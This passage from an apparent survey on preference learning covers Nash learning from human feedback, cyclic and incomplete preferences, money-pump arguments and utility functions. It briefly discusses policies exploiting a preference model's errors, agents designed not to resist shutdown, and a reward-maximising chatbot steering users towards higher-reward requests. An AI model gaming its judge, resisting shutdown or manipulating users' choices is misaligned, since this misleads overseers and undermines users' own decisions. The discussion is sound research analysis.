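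Brodkey and colleagues measured typical losses, using people's ratings as utilities. In one study, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with various backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The learning methods saw one simulated comparison per person. The researchers then compared what each of several overlapping groups got with the best single lottery for that group, and reported the worst result:

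| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Lottery adapted to the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups, so its worst result was worse than that of random choice. The adapted policy learns a lottery for each group and blends those of the groups the user belongs to. Knowing something about the user helped more here than the equilibrium did, but the benefit may be smaller for other groups, because the researchers deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average.

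Asking each person more questions would also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then maximise average utility or choose an objective that gives more weight to the worst off.

### Random answers

Drawing the answer at random is odd when people expect consistency. In the earlier example, where preferences among three medical answers judged on accuracy, clarity and brevity form a cycle, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. A third of patients therefore get the least accurate answer, and two people with the same question may get different advice.

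Language models already vary their answers, and the lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every alternative. If judges can recognise the correct answer to a factual question, that answer will usually be the Condorcet winner. A developer could also draw an answer once for each user, so that nobody gets conflicting answers from one day to the next. But when preferences form a cycle because answers are compared on different criteria, asking users which criterion matters to them is better than any lottery.

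### Errors in the preference model

A small error in an estimated win rate can change the lottery sharply. Suppose C's win rate against A in the three-option example were 51% instead of 60%. The lottery would then choose C 78% of the time and A 20%. If the preference model underestimated that win rate by two percentage points, at 49%, A would beat both other options, and the lottery would always choose A.

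Munos and colleagues give a contrasting example, in which three types of people have preferences that together form a balanced cycle. When the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the lottery gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the lottery gives them 33%, 33% and 34% of the time, while a reward maximiser switches from always giving the first response to always giving the second. The lottery is therefore steadier than a reward maximiser near a balanced cycle, but it can jump when one majority is close to a tie. The penalty for moving away from the starting model smooths such jumps for both methods.

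Training can also exploit a preference model's mistakes, as it can with a reward model. In the summarisation experiment, the best policy beat the reward-trained one 76.9% of the time according to the preference model used in training, after an adjustment for distance from the starting model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it won 59.8% of the time. For self-play, the figures were 74.1% and 48.9%, so the apparent advantage disappeared. The adjustment may explain part of the gap between judges, but a policy trained to win by one judge's standards will probably score higher with that judge than with another.

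### Use in deployed systems

There is little public evidence that developers use Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in deployed systems. Halpern and colleagues refer to "deployed NLHF" but don't name a system that uses it.

Some current training comes close to self-play, perhaps without aiming for an equilibrium. For example, NVIDIA's method for Nemotron-Cascade 2 turns a judge's pairwise comparisons into reward scores. If a response's score is its share of wins against other responses from the current model, it is the same reward that self-play uses. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The three can still tie within one group of samples, but over many groups, a policy that often gives A will have C compared with A more often, which raises C's reward. Training could therefore respond to cycles even though each response gets a single score at every step, but like other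 forms of self-play, it might keep cycling through the responses instead of settling.

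## Should learned preferences be required to be transitive and independent of context?

Economists often defend transitivity with the money pump argument, in which a trader repeatedly charges someone with cyclic preferences to swap one option for another they prefer. If the argument works, cyclic preferences are a mistake, and a system that learns them has learned something the person would probably want to correct.

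### The money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a recruit in 1955 who has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs only $500. But they prefer C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean allows any swap for a $20 bribe:

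| Swap | Recruit's reason | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | Much better pay | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $60 |

The recruit now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A recruit with foresight can avoid this. They know that if they accept the second swap, they will also accept the third and end up with A, $60 poorer. They would rather stop at C, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

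Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave the recruit with A. If the recruit refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free, and if they refuse that too, A for C for free. The recruit would accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B, so they pay. Yet they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

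An older money pump also worked against people with foresight, but it assumed that they would still trust themselves to be rational after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call that assumption implausible. The dean's new offers don't require that assumption, because the recruit pays at the first step and the dealing ends there.

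The argument has six main premises:

- Someone who prefers one option to another would pay at least a little to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free.
- A choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those already gone.
- People can predict their own later choices, at least while they have made no irrational ones.
- A situation like the one in the dean's office is possible.
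- If some preferences would make a person act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Critics often attack the third premise. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2013) describes the common reply that someone who sees the exploitation coming can refuse to trade at all. But the recruit would have to keep refusing when the dean offers C, which they prefer to A at that moment.

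Gustafsson considers several ways of sticking to such a plan and rejects them all. If the recruit turns down C while still preferring it, they act against their own preferences. If making the plan changes their preferences, they escape only because their preferences are no longer cyclic. They might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being exploited, for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost.

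That last answer is less convincing than the others, since many people think having made a plan is some reason to keep it. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. Still, a recruit who must keep overruling their own preferences to avoid losing money has a good reason to reconsider them.

Gustafsson does not claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm in practice. A cycle could cost money when an AI agent shops or negotiates for someone, because the agent may make a series of trades, unlike a chatbot that answers a single question.

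### Cycles that may be reasonable

Some economists and philosophers think a person can have good reasons for a cycle. In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory*, in which people compare what they would get from each option with what they would have got from the other. Large regrets count for more than their size. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of red, blue and green balls:

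| Option | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £20 | £30 |

A pays £10 more than B if the ball is red or green, but £20 less if it is blue. If regret is proportional to the square of the difference, the one large regret outweighs the two small ones by 400 to 200, so the person prefers B to A. By the same reasoning, they prefer C to B and A to C. This cycle is another case of Tversky's theorem, with the colours as the features.

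All three options offer the same chances of the same prizes, so someone who pays to swap one for another gets no better chance of any prize. A defender can reply that regret is a real feeling and worth paying to avoid. With all three options on offer, the person would compare each with both of the others, so the regrets would balance and there would be no reason to pay for a swap. But this defence makes the preferences depend on which options are available.

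Peter Fishburn's non-transitive utility theory, from the same period, gives a number to each *pair* of options, as the General Preference Model does. The minimax argument for maximal lotteries applies here too, so even someone with cyclic preferences has a lottery over the options that they like at least as much as any other lottery. But if the lottery gives them A and they prefer C to A, the dean can begin again unless they stick to the result.

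Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin defend cyclic preferences with *spectrum arguments*. Suppose a year of agony is at level 100 on a scale of pain. Most people would say that pain one level lower but lasting three times as long is worse. After 99 such changes, the result is a barely noticeable ache at level 1 that lasts about 10⁴⁷ years. If every change made things worse, then by transitivity the ache should be worse than the agony, but many people would choose the ache.

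The main reply is that one of these judgements must be wrong. Nobody can imagine 10⁴⁷ years, so perhaps the ache really is worse. Or perhaps mild pain never adds up to agony, however long it lasts. If the agony has a badness of 100 and the ache can never exceed 10, then badness must fall at some step in the sequence, even if we can't tell which, just as we can't say which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap.

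Temkin answers that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Which of two pains is worse depends on their duration when they are nearly equal in intensity, and on their intensity when it differs greatly. This resembles the rule Tversky thought people used to choose between gambles.

Gustafsson's version of the coffee example has a cycle of this kind. The drinker likes sweet coffee but takes less sugar when they can't taste the difference, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three, but three to one.

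Preferences could also form a cycle when people compare drafts of a chatbot's answer. If each extra caveat makes the answer slightly more accurate and hardly any longer, they may prefer the longer draft every time, yet prefer the first draft to the one with 30 caveats. The direct comparison between those two drafts is a better guide than the chain of small comparisons, because people don't notice the extra length until it has added up.

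### When people have no preference

A utility function also requires preferences to be complete. Robert Aumann, quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Philosophers tell these apart with the *small improvement test*. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the two options were equally good, a small improvement to either would decide the choice. But the student would still be torn if he could contribute slightly more to the war, so he is not indifferent but has what philosophers call a *preferential gap*.

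Someone may have no preference between fighting and staying, and still have none when offered a slightly better way of fighting. Scores cannot represent this, because if fighting and staying had the same score, the slightly better way of fighting would have a higher score than both.

When people have to pick a winner, the labels don't show which answers they were unable to compare. Suppose people choose answer A+ over a slightly worse version, A, 90% of the time. They cannot compare either version with answer B, so they choose at random and those pairs split evenly. The log-odds around the loop are 2.2, 0 and 0, so the inability to compare produces a cyclic component even though nobody has cyclic preferences. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. If the starting model gives all three equally often and the penalty λ is 0.1, the trained policy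 gives A+ more than 99% of the time and almost never gives B, although people chose B half the time against A+.

The same percentages could come from two equal groups with firm and opposite views about B. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels may reflect no underlying preference.

Forced choices can also make a consistent person look irrational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently next time. A learner that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as error, and if it is confident about what the person wants, it will have less reason to defer to them.

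*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) looked for signs of indecision in interviews with 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen hesitated, changed their minds or expressed discomfort at least once across three comparisons. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

The researchers then simulated people who choose among patients with five features and are sometimes undecided. The learner wrongly assumed that their forced answers fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much of the available utility its choices lost:

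| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Letting simulated people say they were undecided helped considerably. With a moderate amount of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. It was 1.2% when they had to choose, even though their forced answers fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and 1.8% when the learner discarded undecided answers. Asking whether they were indifferent or torn made almost no further difference. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, whereas real labellers might say they are undecided to avoid effort.

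Offering such an option is easy. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". But the second label doesn't distinguish a pair of bad answers from a hard choice between good ones.

### Can a trader exploit someone with gaps?

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, considers someone who cannot compare a Fabergé egg with their long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to one of them. They might swap the egg for the album, then trade the album and a dollar to get the egg back. They end up a dollar poorer with the egg they started with, though they never chose something they liked less than the alternative.

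Thornley replies that they don't have to do this, because they can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would keep the album rather than trade it for the reduced egg. The rule never makes them act against a preference, because they don't prefer the reduced egg to the album.

Gustafsson objects to this kind of proposal that once the egg has gone, the person has no reason to rule out the reduced egg. This is the same dispute over sunk costs as before, but the rule is easier to defend here because the owner of the album has no preference between the remaining options and may as well use the past to decide, whereas the recruit with the cycle had to turn down a contract they preferred. The case against gaps is therefore weaker than the case against cycles, and Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume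 completeness.

The dispute matters to AI safety partly because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such agents would tend to fill their gaps, because they could gain by doing so. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and change it only if both agree:

| Friend | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
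| John | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| David | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their joint preferences don't rank anchovy against either of the others. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree that each will sometimes allow the trade he would otherwise veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. The agreement would also give them a joint ranking of anchovy against the other two.

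Wentworth and Lorell say their argument is not fully rigorous. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument covers only one short-sighted rule, under which an agent vetoes any trade that looks worse by one of its standards. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule that looks ahead. Among the plans it finds acceptable, the agent drops any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and can still keep the gaps in its preferences. If options it had never thought of keep appearing, it may come to act as if some gaps were filled, but only up to a permanent limit.

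### Good and bad reasons to depend on context

In another of Amartya Sen's examples, a guest who would like an apple politely declines the last one in the bowl but would take one if there were two. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the guest picks an apple from the larger menu and nothing from the smaller one.

The guest declines the last apple because taking it would leave none for anyone else, and would take one if the host brought out more. A learner could use this reason to predict new choices, such as whether the guest will take the last slice of cake. By contrast, when an overpriced medium popcorn makes people choose the large, it changes nothing about the large popcorn, and few people would cite the medium to defend their choice.

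A model that predicts purchases needs to include both effects. A system that chooses *for* people should respect the guest's manners but has no reason to reproduce the decoy effect. Choices alone don't show which kind of effect produced them, so a developer has to look for the reason behind a choice, as with a suspected error.

Some reasons for a choice concern many decisions at once. Flanigan and Si discuss someone who cares mostly about equality and slightly about family. Suppose this person must allocate two grants between two applicants, one of them a relative. If asked about one grant by itself, they can't use equality to decide, because the fair choice depends on who gets the other grant. Their answers therefore reveal only the slight preference for family, and a learner that treats each decision separately would give the relative both grants. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of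 such comparisons could reveal how much the person cares about equality. They suggest asking people about their priorities directly.

### The case against utility functions, and the best defence

Tan and colleagues argue that utility functions represent human preferences poorly, even when they can reproduce people's choices. A function over whole histories can fit almost any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, we could give that sequence a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0. The function would fit perfectly but would not predict what the person will buy next week. Many other utility functions would take too long to maximise for anyone to act on them consistently.

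Tan and colleagues' deeper objection is that preferences come from reasons. A person may prefer one answer to another for its honesty, kindness or humour, and the final score doesn't record which. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other where possible, and then chooses. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

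Several existing tools can represent the gaps. One gives each option a range instead of a single number, and counts an option as better than another only if its whole range is higher. In the earlier example, A could have the range 1 to 2, A+ the range 3 to 4, and B the range 0 to 5. A+ is then better than A, but B's range overlaps both, so B is neither better nor worse than either.

Another approach keeps a separate score for each value and counts an option as better only if it is better by one value and no worse by the others. Wang objects that it treats too many choices as hard. A piece of cake scores higher on taste than preventing the Holocaust, so the method would treat even the choice between those two as hard.

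Tan and colleagues also warn about rewards that depend on context. If a chatbot usually receives a reward of 5 for writing an email and 2 for fixing code, and tries to maximise its total over many conversations, it has an incentive to steer users towards asking for emails. With a reward model, the difference between 5 and 2 may not mean anything, because the scores belong to different prompts. Tan and colleagues propose that a system should have complete preferences within each context but incomplete preferences across contexts, so that it would try to do each task well without trying to change the task. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

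The best defence of utility functions is that they can be useful without being exact. Tan and colleagues themselves point out that they are useful largely because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a new choice, whereas a few well-chosen scores can provide that guidance. They also accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a narrow task. Someone who cannot compare two careers may easily say how much clarity they would give up for brevity in an email.

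A system also has to do something when people's preferences don't settle a choice. A single score gives it an answer, but a chatbot can easily ask the user instead. The defence of a single score is therefore strongest for small, routine choices, where asking would be a nuisance and a slightly wrong trade-off does little harm.

### Whose preferences have to be consistent?

The money pump argument gives people a reason to make their own preferences transitive. A model of someone else's preferences should describe them accurately, including any inconsistencies, just as a psychologist can report a patient's contradictory beliefs without sharing them. Transitivity may still be a sensible starting assumption when data are scarce, because most people's choices are close to transitive, but enough evidence should be able to overturn it.

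The requirement is easier to justify when a system acts on the preferences it learns. If an AI agent made every swap the recruit preferred, it would hand the dean $20 each time. But an agent that knows about the cycle can avoid being exploited if it refuses to pay for a contract it has already given up, or shows the recruit the cycle and asks what to do. Gustafsson's main objection to sticking to a plan was that it means acting against your own preferences. This objection is weaker for an agent that is spending someone else's money and has no preference of its own for C.

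Filling in gaps in someone's preferences is riskier. Tan and colleagues worry about systems that rank careers or forms of society on people's behalf, then steer them towards the highest-ranked options before they have made up their minds.

A group can be exploited even when none of its members is irrational. Suppose three people's consistent rankings produce a majority cycle, and they vote on each of the dean's swaps. If the fee is small enough, each swap will win two of the three votes, and after three swaps all three people will be poorer. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that groups of agents do not in general behave like a single agent. The other replies that competent members would find ways to avoid missing guaranteed gains, as the friends with the pizza did.

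The three voters can avoid the money pump by voting once and keeping the result, without anyone changing their mind. But whichever option they keep, two of them would have preferred another. Requiring a group's preferences to be transitive therefore means overruling a majority, and the money pump provides no basis for choosing which one. Tan and colleagues would rather have the people affected negotiate standards for what each kind of system should do than have developers combine those people's preferences into one ranking.
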